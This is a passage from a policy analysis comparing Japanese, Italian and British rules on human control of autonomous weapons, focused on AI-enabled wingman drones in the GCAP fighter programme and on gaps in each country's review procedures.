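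| B-4, verifiability and transparency | Can others check the methods, data and algorithms later, and is it clear who has to account for them? | After a wrong attack, can investigators find out why the software chose that aircraft? |
| B-5, reliability and validity | Do the tests use a variety of measures and realistic data, and has the project considered security? | Do the labels stay accurate when an enemy jams the radar? |
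| B-6, safety | Does the design include a mechanism that reduces the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents? | Does the wingman hold its fire when the link fails? |
| B-7, compliance with law | Are there measures to keep the equipment's use within the law and internal rules? | Can a commander block attacks inside an air corridor that airliners use? |

Some of the bias-detection tools in the appendix compare how software treats people of different sexes or races. In the wingman, bias would more often mean that the software recognises some aircraft less reliably than others, for example because the air force has few recordings of them.

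### Four chances to find a problem

Technical reviews take place at milestones, and the ministry gives four examples: before the project begins, before it approves the design, before testing and before operational use. It does not assign particular questions to each milestone, so the following is a rough illustration of how the wingman might go through them.

The reviewers read the plan before the project begins. They would want it to state what the pilot and the software each do in the two remaining modes, and where the training data will come from. The legal and policy review also happens before the project begins, and its reviewers might find it useful to know whether the technical specialists think the plan is feasible.

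The review before design approval is probably the most important for engagement authority. By then the project office has drawings of the pilot's display and a specification for the messages between the fighter and the wingman. If the design has no cancel message, or shows the pilot a label without the evidence for it, engineers can still fix this fairly cheaply.

Before testing, the reviewers would check that the trials can reveal the errors they worry about. For example, a trial with only hostile aircraft could not show how the system treats airliners. The reviewers would also want safeguards in case the prototype acts in unintended ways while carrying a missile.

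Before operational use, the reviewers can compare the plan with test results. Suppose pilots in single-target mode approved 97 per cent of the software's proposals, including most of the wrong ones. The approval button would work and a human would be in the loop, but the pilots would be relying too heavily on the software. The reviewers could ask for a better display, more training or fewer wingmen per pilot.

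The ministry states that it will cancel a project that fails the legal and policy review, but it does not say the same of one that fails the technical review. The detailed questions about when and how a pilot controls an attack belong to B-1, which is part of the technical review, so it is not clear that officials could enforce it. They could presumably withhold approval of the design or delay the tests, and they are supposed to keep confirming A-1 and A-2 until development ends.

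The ministry also recommends involving the equipment's users from the earliest possible stage. Units of the Self-Defense Forces would try out prototypes, and developers would use the units' evaluations to improve the design. Once the units can manage the remaining risks, they take over responsibility for doing so. This arrangement is sensible for the wingman, because test pilots who know the software well may not make the mistakes that a tired squadron pilot makes.

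### Projects outside the screening

The Guideline defines AI as machine learning, so it does not cover software that follows rules written by engineers, however much freedom that software has to attack. The radar-hunting wingman described earlier could compare signals with a stored library, choose a radar and fire at it using only fixed rules. Japan's general commitment concerns autonomy, so it would still apply to that weapon, but the Guideline's reviews would not.

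The screening covers research and development but not purchases. If Japan bought a finished foreign wingman drone, such as the MQ-28 it has shown interest in, the Guideline would not require the ministry to put it through the reviews. The AI policy the ministry adopted in July 2024 was broader. According to The Japan News, it called for legal checks both when the ministry researches AI equipment and when it introduces it. The Guideline repeats the promise not to introduce unlawful equipment but has no procedure for checking purchases.

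Changes after development may also escape review. Suppose the wingman enters service with only single-target mode switched on, and five years later the air force activates zone mode because pilots trust the software. The change would not require a new prototype, so it probably would not count as a research and development project. But the machine, rather than the pilot, would then choose individual targets.

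Within research and development, the ministry applies the Guideline mainly to projects that build prototypes. The Japanese text qualifies this with "in principle", so the ministry could exempt a prototype project or review one that builds no prototype. Early laboratory work on target recognition might therefore go ahead without review, even if a weapon later depends on it.

For projects that had already started in June 2025, the ministry said it would consider what to do case by case, based on the Guideline's purpose and the progress of the work. These projects could face anything from all the remaining reviews to very little review. Flexibility is reasonable because reviewing the initial concept makes little sense for a prototype that is about to fly, but the ministry has stated no minimum that every project must meet.

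This exception covers a large part of the work that the ministry uses to illustrate the Guideline. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) shows four projects:

| Project | Japanese fiscal years |
|---|---|
| Long-endurance uncrewed submarine | 2019 to 2024 |
| AI for uncrewed aircraft | 2022 to 2027 |
| Combat-support uncrewed boat | 2024 to 2030 |
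| System of uncrewed ground vehicles | 2025 to 2027 |

The submarine project was due to end before the Guideline existed, and the aircraft and boat projects were due to start before then. Only the ground vehicle project, due to start in the fiscal year that began in April 2025, could have started afterwards. The ministry can therefore decide case by case how much to screen the project on AI for uncrewed aircraft, the one closest to a GCAP wingman.

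### Whether the Guideline applies to GCAP

The Guideline does not mention GCAP or projects that Japan runs jointly with other countries. Neither the ministry nor the Diet, Japan's parliament, appears to have said publicly how the Guideline applies to GCAP or to work managed by an international agency.

If it does apply, GCAP would come under the exception for existing projects. Japan's Ministry of Defense told industry in 2023 that Japan had begun developing its next fighter in October 2020, with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as lead contractor, and that the three governments had announced the joint project in December 2022. The ministry would then have to consider how far the work had progressed. Some of the fighter's key requirements were still open in the second half of 2026, so a technical review could influence the controls through which a pilot approves targets. It is more natural to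 see the July 2026 contract as another stage of the same project, though a ministry lawyer could perhaps argue that it began a new one.

GCAP's organisation makes it doubtful that the Guideline applies. J-Defense's *防衛装備庁長官が英国訪問、日英カウンシルとGCAP協議を実施(7月31日)* (2026) records that ATLA's commissioner, visiting Britain in July 2026, welcomed the contract that GIGO, the international organisation, had concluded with Edgewing. Japan's defence ministry is not a party to that contract. The ministry's standing directive on equipment research and development also defines research as work that ATLA carries out, which does not fit a design that Edgewing produces for GIGO. However, the Guideline does not cite this definition, so the directive is only a hint about how officials might read the Guideline.

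The screening procedure is written for projects that have a ministry project office reviewers can question and that the ministry can cancel. In GCAP, Japanese officials could raise objections with the Agency, but they could not order Edgewing to redesign a cockpit that Britain and Italy are also buying. There is still a reasonable argument for screening the aircraft, because Japan promised not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons and is helping to pay for and design it. It would be odd if the ministry could avoid its own screening by sharing a project with two partners.

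Uncrewed aircraft that Japan develops by itself are a simpler case. In December 2025 a ministry committee heard about the budget and progress of the new fighter and about a separate review of uncrewed aircraft to fly with it, according to Army Recognition's *Japan confirms 2035 timeline for new sixth generation fighter*. If that review leads to a new Japanese prototype with machine-learning software that affects its weapons, the Guideline would apply in full.

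Even then, the reviewers would need to look beyond the wingman, because the pilot would see and approve the proposed target on a display in the GCAP fighter. They could not properly answer the B-1 and B-2 questions about timing and over-reliance without knowing how that display works. Japan could therefore screen the wingman thoroughly and still depend on Edgewing for information about the display.

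### Ministry officials as judges

The defence ministry judges its own projects, which is why The Japan Times identified objectivity and reliability as a key challenge. Outside experts can give opinions on technical risks, but ministry officials make the decision. Jiji Press reported that the foreign ministry, which represents Japan in the international talks on autonomous weapons, takes no part in the reviews.

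The defence ministry answered that it regularly shares its thinking on LAWS with the foreign ministry. This may help the two ministries interpret the policy in the same way, but it does not make the reviews more independent, because diplomats cannot object to projects they do not see.

Keeping the reviews inside the ministry is practical because weapon designs are secret and the people who understand how a fighter pilot works are mostly in the armed forces or the companies that supply them. The reviewers are separate from the project office they question, but they work for the same organisation, which wants AI to compensate for its shortage of personnel. Hinata-Yamaguchi writes that the defence institutions' AI offices remain small and many of their projects are at an early stage. In such a small community, reviewers may well have to judge past or future colleagues.

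The reviews also depend on what companies disclose. To answer the questions on bias and verifiability, reviewers may need a contractor's training data and algorithms, which the contractor may regard as trade secrets. Jiji Press pointed out that the Guideline has no legal force, so the ministry might have to require disclosure in its contracts. A senior ministry official told Jiji that the ministry would seek a balance through dialogue with industry, including on how to protect intellectual property.

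Contract terms would be a better safeguard than dialogue alone, because a company that has won the work has little reason to volunteer information that could delay it. Such terms would be harder to arrange for GCAP, because the ministry does not sign Edgewing's contract and some of the relevant software may belong to British or Italian companies.

The ministry could partly answer the criticism by publishing how many projects it had reviewed, approved and cancelled, which would not reveal any designs. The Guideline does not require this. Without such figures, outsiders could not tell whether the process had stopped several dangerous weapons or had never rejected anything.

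### Developments since June 2025

The ministry said it would set out the detailed review procedures and the organisation of the reviews separately, but it does not appear to have published them or the outcome of any review. It also does not seem to have issued a second version of the Guideline, which it calls a "living document" that it will update.

The ministry did replace the AI policy on which the Guideline rests. On 15 November 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that the ministry would not hesitate to make necessary revisions because AI changes so quickly (Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*). The new policy, called the Defence AI Vision, followed on 27 November. It again states that the ministry does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons outside human control (UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense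 Forces*), so the policy behind A-2 survived the revision.

The Vision makes it a fundamental principle that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", whereas the 2024 policy required human involvement. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* describes this as stronger language on human oversight. The new wording is stronger on who is responsible for an attack, but it would not necessarily stop a wingman from choosing its own targets. A separate principle, that people should not blindly accept AI recommendations, is closer to the B-2 question about over-reliance and would help more in single-target mode.

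The Vision also requires operational deployment to comply with international humanitarian law and Japanese law, so its principles extend beyond development. Press accounts do not mention a new review procedure for deployment. The ministry may also have to revisit the Guideline's restriction to machine learning, because the Guideline takes its definition of AI from the 2024 policy that the Vision revised.

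## Italy's treaty position and its rules at home

Italy wants states to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others in a new protocol to the CCW. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The ban would cover weapons that cannot be developed and used in accordance with IHL. The regulations would cover weapons that can comply with IHL and have "decision-making autonomy in critical functions", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Italy therefore appears to accept that some weapons may lawfully choose and attack targets by themselves. Unlike Japan, which has described what it does not intend to build, Italy has mostly described the treaty it wants.

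### What each tier contains

Italy explained the approach at length in a submission that the UN Secretary-General published alongside those of other states in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It would ban weapons that

- are inherently indiscriminate,
- have effects that nobody can limit, anticipate or control,
- cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or
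- operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

Like Japan's ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, the last entry joins its conditions with "and", so an air force might avoid it by naming a commander for each wingman.

Italy has left itself less room than Japan to relax this ban later. Japan relies partly on doubts about present technology. Italy puts weapons outside human control in the same tier as weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and argues that only a human can be held accountable under IHL.

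For the regulated tier, Italy would assess what a weapon can do, test it and train its operators, or limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operations. It would also require deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms. People throughout the chain of command would need an understanding of the weapon adequate for their level of responsibility.

Italy could regulate, rather than ban, the wingman that a pilot clears to attack type A radars in one valley for thirty minutes. Tests would have to show that it reliably distinguishes military radars from civilian ones, and it would need a fail-safe for a lost link. Italy does not define "fail-safe", but the obvious choice is to hold fire.

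### Which weapons Italy counts as autonomous

Italy told the GGE in September 2025 that it defines LAWS as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention (Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, *Section I*, 2025). It said this implies artificial intelligence in all three phases. Italy repeated the definition at the March 2026 session, but referred to "autonomy" in the three phases instead of artificial intelligence (Permanent Mission of Italy, *Section I*, 2026).

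The March wording is clearer about weapons that follow fixed rules, which can be autonomous even if engineers would not call their software AI. Italy presented the March definition as one it had given before, so it may not have intended a change. The wording still matters because an Italian rule based on autonomy would cover fixed-rule weapons, while Japan's screening of AI projects does not.

Italy counts a weapon as a LAWS only if it is autonomous in all three phases, so a wingman that relies on its pilot to identify targets is not one. Neither tier would then apply to the wingman, although the rest of IHL would.

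The category includes pre-authorised engagement, as it does in the December 2025 draft. In March, Italy called the draft's treatment of this and related points a "balanced and pragmatic compromise". The two tiers therefore apply to the wingman in the valley.

Italy has been more cautious about defensive weapons. In September 2025 it suggested deleting a reference to damaging or destroying objects, so that nobody would read the definition as covering automatic systems that shoot down missiles and drones. By March it preferred to leave such exclusions until states negotiate the instrument itself. An exclusion could matter for a wingman that protects its fighter from incoming missiles, since a pilot may not have time to approve each interception. However, an exclusion for purely defensive systems might not cover a wingman that could also attack crewed aircraft.

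### The final decision to apply force

In one sentence of its 2024 submission to the United Nations, Italy wrote that a system would count as less than fully autonomous, and so escape the ban, if a human operator kept at least the final crucial function. Italy described that function as deciding whether to apply force to a target that has already been identified and selected. This complicates the claim that weapons in the regulated tier may attack by themselves.

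A pilot who approves attacks on a type of radar for the next thirty minutes does not keep that function, because the approval comes before the wingman has found any particular radar. If Italy meant the sentence as a minimum for every lawful weapon, the sentence would ban pre-authorised attacks, and the pilot would have to approve each attack after the software had proposed a target.

But Italy called the human decision "sufficient", so a weapon could also avoid the ban in other ways. Italy's later definition also makes the strict interpretation hard to maintain. A weapon that needs a human decision before each attack does not engage targets without human intervention, so Italy would not class it as a LAWS. If Italy also banned every weapon that can attack without such a decision, the regulated tier would contain no LAWS.

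A provision that Italy supported in March 2026 is further evidence. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft then under discussion, would have states limit the number of engagements that LAWS "can undertake autonomously", along with their targets, duration and area. Negotiators would have little reason to limit autonomous engagements if they intended to forbid them.

The best argument for the strict interpretation is the phrase "at least", which sounds like a minimum. Italy also wrote that an operator should be able to intervene during crucial functions. But that requires less than approving every shot, and a command that cancels an attack might be enough.

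Italy is therefore more likely to permit some weapons that select and attack targets within limits set by humans. A later Italian government that wanted pilots to approve every target could still cite Italy's 2024 sentence, so GCAP's designers should not treat the matter as settled.

Even under the strict interpretation, software could find the radar, label it and put it first in the queue, and the pilot would only accept or refuse. Approval within two seconds would still leave the final decision with a human. To object to such a quick approval, Italy would have to rely on the separate requirement that people understand the weapon and exercise appropriate judgment.

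### How Italy describes the human role

Italy has described the human role it requires in several ways. At an earlier GGE session, Ambassador Leonardo Bencini said the two-tier approach would "preserve sufficient human control", according to the mission's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In its 2024 submission, Italy asked for an appropriate level of human judgment and control. Italy also called the human element crucial throughout a weapon's life cycle, from design, development and production to deployment and use.

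Italy repeated both points in its 2025 report to the UN on military AI, *National report regarding UNGA Resolution 79/239*, and added that it supports "maintaining human control in the decision-making phase to use weapons". That September its diplomats again stressed appropriate human control throughout the life cycle, according to the mission's *Italy's Participation in the Second 2025 Session* (2025). By March 2026 they had adopted the GGE's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and called the provision containing it "of utmost importance".

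The emphasis on the life cycle matters in practice for GCAP because, if designers give a pilot no way to cancel an attack, nobody can add that control by writing better orders for the squadron. Italy's list of stages includes use, which also makes it hard to argue that careful testing can replace a human role in combat. But the list does not settle whether the person involved in use must be the pilot, or at which step that person must act.

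"Context-appropriate" leaves that to the circumstances, so two air forces could accept the same phrase and give their pilots very different tasks.

### Whether Italy's wording is stricter than Japan's

Italy's phrase "human control in the decision-making phase to use weapons" is, in its ordinary meaning, stricter than Japan's "human involvement". Someone can be involved in a decision without being able to change it, while control implies that the person could have changed the result. Italy also applies control specifically to the decision to use weapons, whereas Japan has not tied human judgment to a particular step of an attack.

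If a pilot had to approve targets without seeing any evidence for the software's labels, a strict Italian official could object that the pilot did not control the decision and could demand a better display or more time. A Japanese official could do the same, but would rely on Japan's additional reference to an appropriate level of human judgment.

Italy's phrase has a weakness, though, because "to use weapons" could refer to different decisions. A wingman is part of a weapon system, so a commander who sends it on a mission has already decided to use a weapon. On that view, human control over the launch might be enough, even if the wingman later chose its own targets. Requiring human control over the decision to attack a particular radar would be much stricter.

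Earlier Italian statements support a wider view of the decision. In an October 2022 statement to the UN, Italy asked for full respect for IHL throughout "the entire decision-making process leading to the use of force". If Italy still sees the decision as a process, a human involved only at take-off would not control all of it. But the 2022 phrase is about obeying the law, and a human could arguably control a process by setting its limits in advance.

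The choice between "control" and "involvement" also should not be given too much weight. In 2024 Italy endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a set of principles from an international summit on military AI in Seoul, which calls for "appropriate human involvement". A few months later it endorsed the Paris Declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapons, so Italian officials evidently find the two terms compatible. Japan's wording has changed too, and its defence ministry's November 2026 policy refers to fully autonomous lethal weapons outside human control.

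Italy's wording is therefore somewhat stricter on the human role in an attack, but Japan's commitment applies more directly to its own weapons. In the national report, Italy supported a principle and proposed a treaty but made no equivalent promise about its own projects. A company designing a wingman could more easily check its design against Japan's promise, though the answer might be uncertain.

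### The changes Italy sought in March 2026

Italy supports human control in general, but at the March 2026 session its delegate accepted the removal of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" from a part of the draft about existing law. In the mission's *Section II* (2026), Italy explained that it fully supported the concept but understood why the chair wanted to develop it elsewhere.

That other part contained the measures that would specify what human control requires. In the mission's *Section III* (2026), Italy backed a provision requiring human intervention before a weapon significantly changes its mission parameters. It said this would limit systems that keep learning after activation and alter the parameters humans have set. If the wingman found no type A radars in its valley, it could not move to the next valley or start attacking type B without human intervention. Because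 the provision covers only significant changes, it leaves smaller ones open, such as continuing the search for two more minutes.

Italy wanted more flexibility about predicting a weapon's effects. It asked for wording closer to Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which forbids indiscriminate attacks, and for an acknowledgement that nobody can anticipate every effect, especially one with an external cause. That acknowledgement is reasonable when a lorry unexpectedly drives up to a radar after the wingman has launched its missile, but it would be a poor excuse for failing to foresee enemy jamming of the link, because jamming is a normal part of air combat.

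Italy also worried that a provision against making, acquiring and stockpiling unlawful LAWS could hold back technological research. This concern is partly valid for an aircraft still in development. A prototype wingman might confuse civilian and military radars too often to be used lawfully, and engineers would need to build and test it to fix the problem. But a broad exception for research would weaken the treaty when designs are cheapest to change.

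Another provision would have limited LAWS to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Italy thought it unnecessary because the draft already prohibited weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The two provisions overlap only partly, because soldiers are lawful targets but are not objects. Removing the provision could therefore allow a wingman that attacks infantry, though it would make no difference to one that attacks radars. The provision on autonomous engagements would still limit the geographical area.

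#### Four changes to the safeguards

Italy's proposed changes in the mission's *Section IV* (2026) concern what states should do before deploying LAWS and while LAWS are in service.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Italy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | States should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limits and effects. | People should understand these things "adequately", or the text should have a similar qualifier. |
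| Testing | Tests should include realistic simulations. | Tests should reflect actual battlefield conditions. |
| Training | Training should cover the chain of command and "human operators". | Training should cover "personnel" involved in the chain of command and control. |
| Security | There is no separate provision. | States should consider physical security, cyberattacks, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapon. |

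None of these changes determines who approves an attack. The word "adequately" would affect how well people must understand a wingman before they use it. Italy wanted the qualifier so as not to "unduly constrain command actions". Without it, a lawyer could argue that a commander must keep wingmen on the ground until people understand how they behave in every circumstance. Nobody could meet that standard for software that learns from data, because testers can try only some of the signals an enemy might transmit.

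With the qualifier, a commander could send the wingmen if people understood them well enough for that mission. For example, a pilot might know that the software identifies type A radars reliably in open country but makes mistakes near airports. That knowledge could be enough for an attack in an empty valley but not near a city. The danger is that a commander who urgently needs the wingmen will also be judging whether the pilot knows enough. The tests under battlefield conditions that Italy requests would reduce this danger, because they would show the pilot how the wingmen perform when jammed.

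The change to "personnel" is in a clause about guidance, training and instructions. Italy agreed with Russia and South Korea that "human operator" could cause misinterpretation, and the term is unclear for uncrewed wingmen. The fighter pilot gives a wingman its tasks and someone on the ground might monitor its systems, but neither flies it manually. Under Italy's wording, both would need training if they belonged to the chain of command and control, without anyone having to decide which was the operator.

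The disadvantage is that the clause would no longer assume a weapon has an operator. An air force could satisfy it by training a commander who launches the wingman and then leaves it to work alone. Satisfying the clause would not make such an attack lawful, because other parts of the draft would still require human judgment and control. Italy also supported the draft's definition of LAWS, which refers to intervention by a "human operator", so it was not trying to remove operators from the whole text.

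The words "adequately" and "personnel" in Italy's version would mainly give commanders more discretion over how much the pilot must know and who must receive training. There is only weak evidence that they are steps towards a smaller role for the pilot. Italy had already asked for "adequate understanding" in 2024, so "adequately" was consistent with its earlier position. A pilot who approves each target under the December draft could still do so under Italy's version.

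Italy's security clause matters for engagement authority because a pilot's approval reaches the wingman over a data link. An enemy who broke into the link might send a false approval or block an order to cancel. Human control would then fail even if the cockpit and the pilot's instructions were sound. Italy had proposed the clause at the previous session and said it had heard no specific objections.

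### Italy after the September agreement

On 31 August 2026, at the final GGE session, Italy's delegation repeated its main demands for prohibitions and regulations and for "the centrality of the human element" (the mission's *Italy's Participation in the Opening of the Second 2026 Session*, 2026). After the group agreed on its elements, Italy welcomed the result as proof that countries can still agree on sensitive subjects (the mission's *The 128 States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, 2026).

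The agreed elements support parts of Italy's approach. Human Rights Watch wrote that the elements restrict systems that cannot comply with international law and affirm that compliance requires human control and judgment. However, they do not create the protocol Italy wants.

On 7 September, in its mission's *Preparatory Committee of the Seventh Review Conference* (2026), Italy commended the agreement and looked forward to "further steps" at the November conference, but did not ask for a protocol on LAWS. A year earlier, the mission had described work towards a protocol as central to Italy's position. Italy had also joined a group of states behind a paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted that November. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, the group, by then 46 countries, said it was ready to move towards negotiations.

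The softer language of September 2026 probably reflects caution before a conference that needed consensus, since Italy did not withdraw its earlier proposal. The talks have now been extended to 2028, and Italy's two tiers are still a proposal, so they do not yet place a treaty obligation on the companies that design GCAP.

### Italian law and the review of weapons

Until states agree on a protocol, Italian weapon projects are subject to existing international law and whatever rules Italy applies at home. Italy adopted a general AI law, Law No. 132, on 23 September 2025. It takes its definitions of AI from the European Union's AI Act. JD Supra's *AI Watch* reports that parliament dropped a separate Italian definition after the European Commission noted that it did not match the Act.

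Neither law specifies who in an air force may authorise an attack. The EU Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 6 of the Italian law also excludes the armed forces' defence activities, although these must still respect constitutional rights. Italian ministers gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees under the law on 10 June 2026. According to The Legal 500, the decrees deal with how the EU Act classifies AI agents and who is liable for damage the agents cause. Neither subject covers what a pilot must check before firing.

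The more relevant legal check is the review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Italy acknowledged in 2024 that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are difficult to review, because the technology is complex and may behave unpredictably when its surroundings change. For example, an uncrewed wingman that hunts for radars might pass every test in southern Italy and then make errors in a region with different civilian radars.

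In March 2026 Italy also backed a provision under which states would review later modifications that significantly affect how LAWS identify, select or engage targets. The provision could cover a case that Japan's screening may not, in which an air force switches on a new mode after development. But an official could argue that switching on an existing function does not modify the weapon, so the provision would work better if it expressly covered switching on such functions.

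Italy also endorses the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which could guide such reviews. Its supporters promise to minimise unintended bias, test military AI rigorously, build safeguards against unintended consequences and define a responsible human chain of command. These promises overlap with Japan's technical requirements, but the declaration is not legally binding and lets each government decide who checks a particular project.

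Italy's 2025 national report contains no description of a domestic counterpart to Japan's project reviews. It includes no list of questions for a project office, no panel that examines a design at fixed stages and no rule that the defence ministry must cancel a project that fails review. Most of the report covers international initiatives, and legal reviews may take place in secret, so the omission does not show that the ministry lacks an internal procedure.

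The question will become more pressing if Italy builds its own uncrewed wingmen. Marrone (2025), in *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK*, reports that the Italian air force sees the GCAP fighter as the centre of a network that includes uncrewed combat aircraft. Italy lags behind in these aircraft, and GCAP could help it catch up. If it builds them, its officials would have to turn "context-appropriate" control into specific requirements, such as how long a wingman may search without fresh approval and what it must do when the link fails.

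## Britain's policy of context-appropriate human involvement

Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the policy statement on which later British rules for military AI are based, set out this requirement. The ministry wrote that involvement could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operational parameters, so a human does not have to approve each attack. For example, a pilot could set the parameters by clearing a wingman to attack type A radars in one valley for thirty minutes. Britain has therefore been more open than Japan or Italy about accepting pre-authorised attacks.

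### The 2022 wording

The ministry argues that people can control AI-enabled weapons properly without always watching them, and that constant supervision could needlessly reduce performance. It gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons, which may have to open fire faster than a human could react. That is a good reason to let a ship's defences fire by themselves, but a weaker one for the radar-hunting wingman, because a pilot will often have more than a second or two to decide whether to attack a radar on the ground. The ministry leaves such distinctions to case-by-case judgment.

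In an annex on LAWS, the Ministry of Defence calls it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. It states that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". Like Japan's "does not intend", this describes present policy. Britain opposes creating such weapons as well as using them, so its commitment already applies while Edgewing is designing the aircraft.

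Britain's commitment is broader than Japan's in one respect, because it is not limited to lethal force. Japan might argue that its commitment does not cover a wingman that attacks only enemy drones, because they carry no people. Britain requires human involvement in such attacks too, although the absence of people could be a reason to accept less of it.

Britain's legal objection is also firmer than Japan's. Japan doubts that fully autonomous lethal weapons can comply with IHL "at least in the present moment", whereas the British ministry wrote that using weapons without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement could not satisfy the law's fundamental principles. Better software would not remove that objection, but it could lead officials to consider less involvement appropriate, so pilots could do less without any change to the British rule.

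### Who assesses a weapon, and when

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned the policy into duties for its staff through *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). This internal directive covers AI from early research through purchase and use to disposal. Its description of AI includes expert systems, which follow rules written by people, so it may cover some fixed-rule weapons that Japan's screening misses.

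Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Royal Air Force, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. UK Defence Journal reports that all the major organisations have done so. Each organisation's board must also send an annual statement of assurance, backed by evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

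A project team must assess ethical risks at the start and again when a material change affects the overall risk. It must identify everyone the system could affect, including the people it attacks, and analyse which functions belong to humans and which to the AI. If the system has several modes, the team must do this for each one. The team must also explain where humans are involved in each approved use and who is accountable.

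These duties would matter for the wingman that enters service with only single-target mode switched on. If its design included zone mode, in which the machine chooses targets within a block of airspace, the British team would have to analyse that mode too. If the air force switched zone mode on five years later, officials would have to re-examine how humans control the weapon in its new use. Japan's screening might not cover that change.

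The level of approval depends on the project's risk rating:

| Ethical risk | Who approves the project |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the ministry's investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

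The ministry bases the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This sensibly rewards good safeguards, but it also gives teams a reason to be optimistic about them. For example, a team might assume that pilots will notice when the wingman mistakes an airliner for a fighter. It could then rate the risk as moderate and keep the decision within the air force, even though tired pilots often accept the software's label. AI that contributes to physical attacks merits "special attention" under the directive, but the wording leaves unclear whether every such project must go to the ministry's central AI policy unit or only those with a high rating.

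Teams must test AI across the conditions they designed it for, including unusual cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them. They must also consider what it should do when it fails. The ministry mentions both "fail safe" and "fail operational", so a wingman that loses its link would not automatically have to hold its fire. If a system poses an unacceptable ethical risk, staff must halt its development or deployment until they can manage that risk.

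Japan's reviewers decide before a project starts whether its concept is acceptable, and the defence ministry cancels the project if it is not. Britain's defence ministry thinks it much more likely than Japan's does that a team can make a concept acceptable, so it concentrates on how the team builds and uses the system and sends riskier projects to more senior people. The British process also covers purchases and operational use, which Japan's Guideline largely leaves out.

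#### AI from other countries

The directive also covers AI that Britain obtains from partners. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that other countries may develop AI in ways incompatible with British policy. Before Britain uses a partner's AI, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets the 2022 policy. If Japanese or Italian engineers wrote the software that ranks targets in a GCAP fighter, the British officer would need enough information about it to make that judgment.

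The duty is weaker when a partner uses British AI. The officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy. The directive uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for obligations. Britain could thus refuse to use a partner's mode that it considered unacceptable, but the directive gives it no control over how the partner uses that mode.

The ministry also called the directive an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the additional risk. That flexibility is reasonable for old software, but even a requirement that says "must" does not guarantee compliance on a particular weapon.

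### The dispute over a definition

A House of Lords committee examined British policy in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. It concluded that without a working definition of autonomous weapons Britain could not easily make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) reproduces the two definitions that the committee wanted the government to adopt:

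- **Fully autonomous weapons** need no more input from an operator after activation to identify targets, choose among them and attack them with lethal force.
- **Partially autonomous weapons** can make some of their own decisions, to varying degrees, in critical functions such as identifying or engaging a target.

Britain previously used a definition of autonomous weapons. According to *Lords AI committee*, by the British campaign group Article 36, an earlier House of Lords committee criticised that definition for hampering international agreement. The group warned that it set such a high threshold for autonomy that Britain could acquire weapons without acceptable human control and still not count them as autonomous.

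The new committee had received written evidence that a narrow definition might quickly become outdated. But according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, the committee thought that a future-proof definition was possible and that other states already had flexible ones.

In February 2024 the British government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. It feared that campaigners would use any definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, and that adversaries might ignore the treaty. It also objected to defining a weapon by what it could do, because a ban might then cover a system whose controls prevented it from acting autonomously in practice.

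That second objection is relevant to GCAP because a wingman might have zone mode in its software but need a commander's code to unlock it. Britain would want to judge the wingman together with that lock. The GGE's chair took a different approach in September 2026, saying that whether a system is a LAWS depends on what it can do, although being a LAWS does not make a weapon unlawful.

The committee's proposed definition would also have caused a problem that the government did not mention. Under that definition, a wingman that attacks radars within limits set by its pilot would be fully autonomous, because it engages them without further intervention. Britain had promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons, but had also written that setting operational parameters could be sufficient human involvement. Adopting the definition would have forced Britain to give up one of those positions or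 reword its promise.

Members of the Lords disagreed about the refusal to define autonomous weapons when they debated the report in April 2024. Earl Attlee was relaxed about it, because a definition might exclude unanticipated developments (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)). Another speaker complained that the 2022 policy acknowledged a line that machines should not cross but lacked detail on where it was. The complaint is fair, but a definition would only partly have answered it, because officials would still have had to decide how much human control each weapon needed.

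#### What the government did explain

The Ministry of Defence says the appropriate level of human involvement depends on factors such as a weapon's purpose, its surroundings and the threats it faces. Naval combat or fast air defence might justify more autonomy than fighting in a complex urban area. On that reasoning, Britain could let an uncrewed wingman choose which radars to attack in an empty valley but require a pilot to approve each target near a town.

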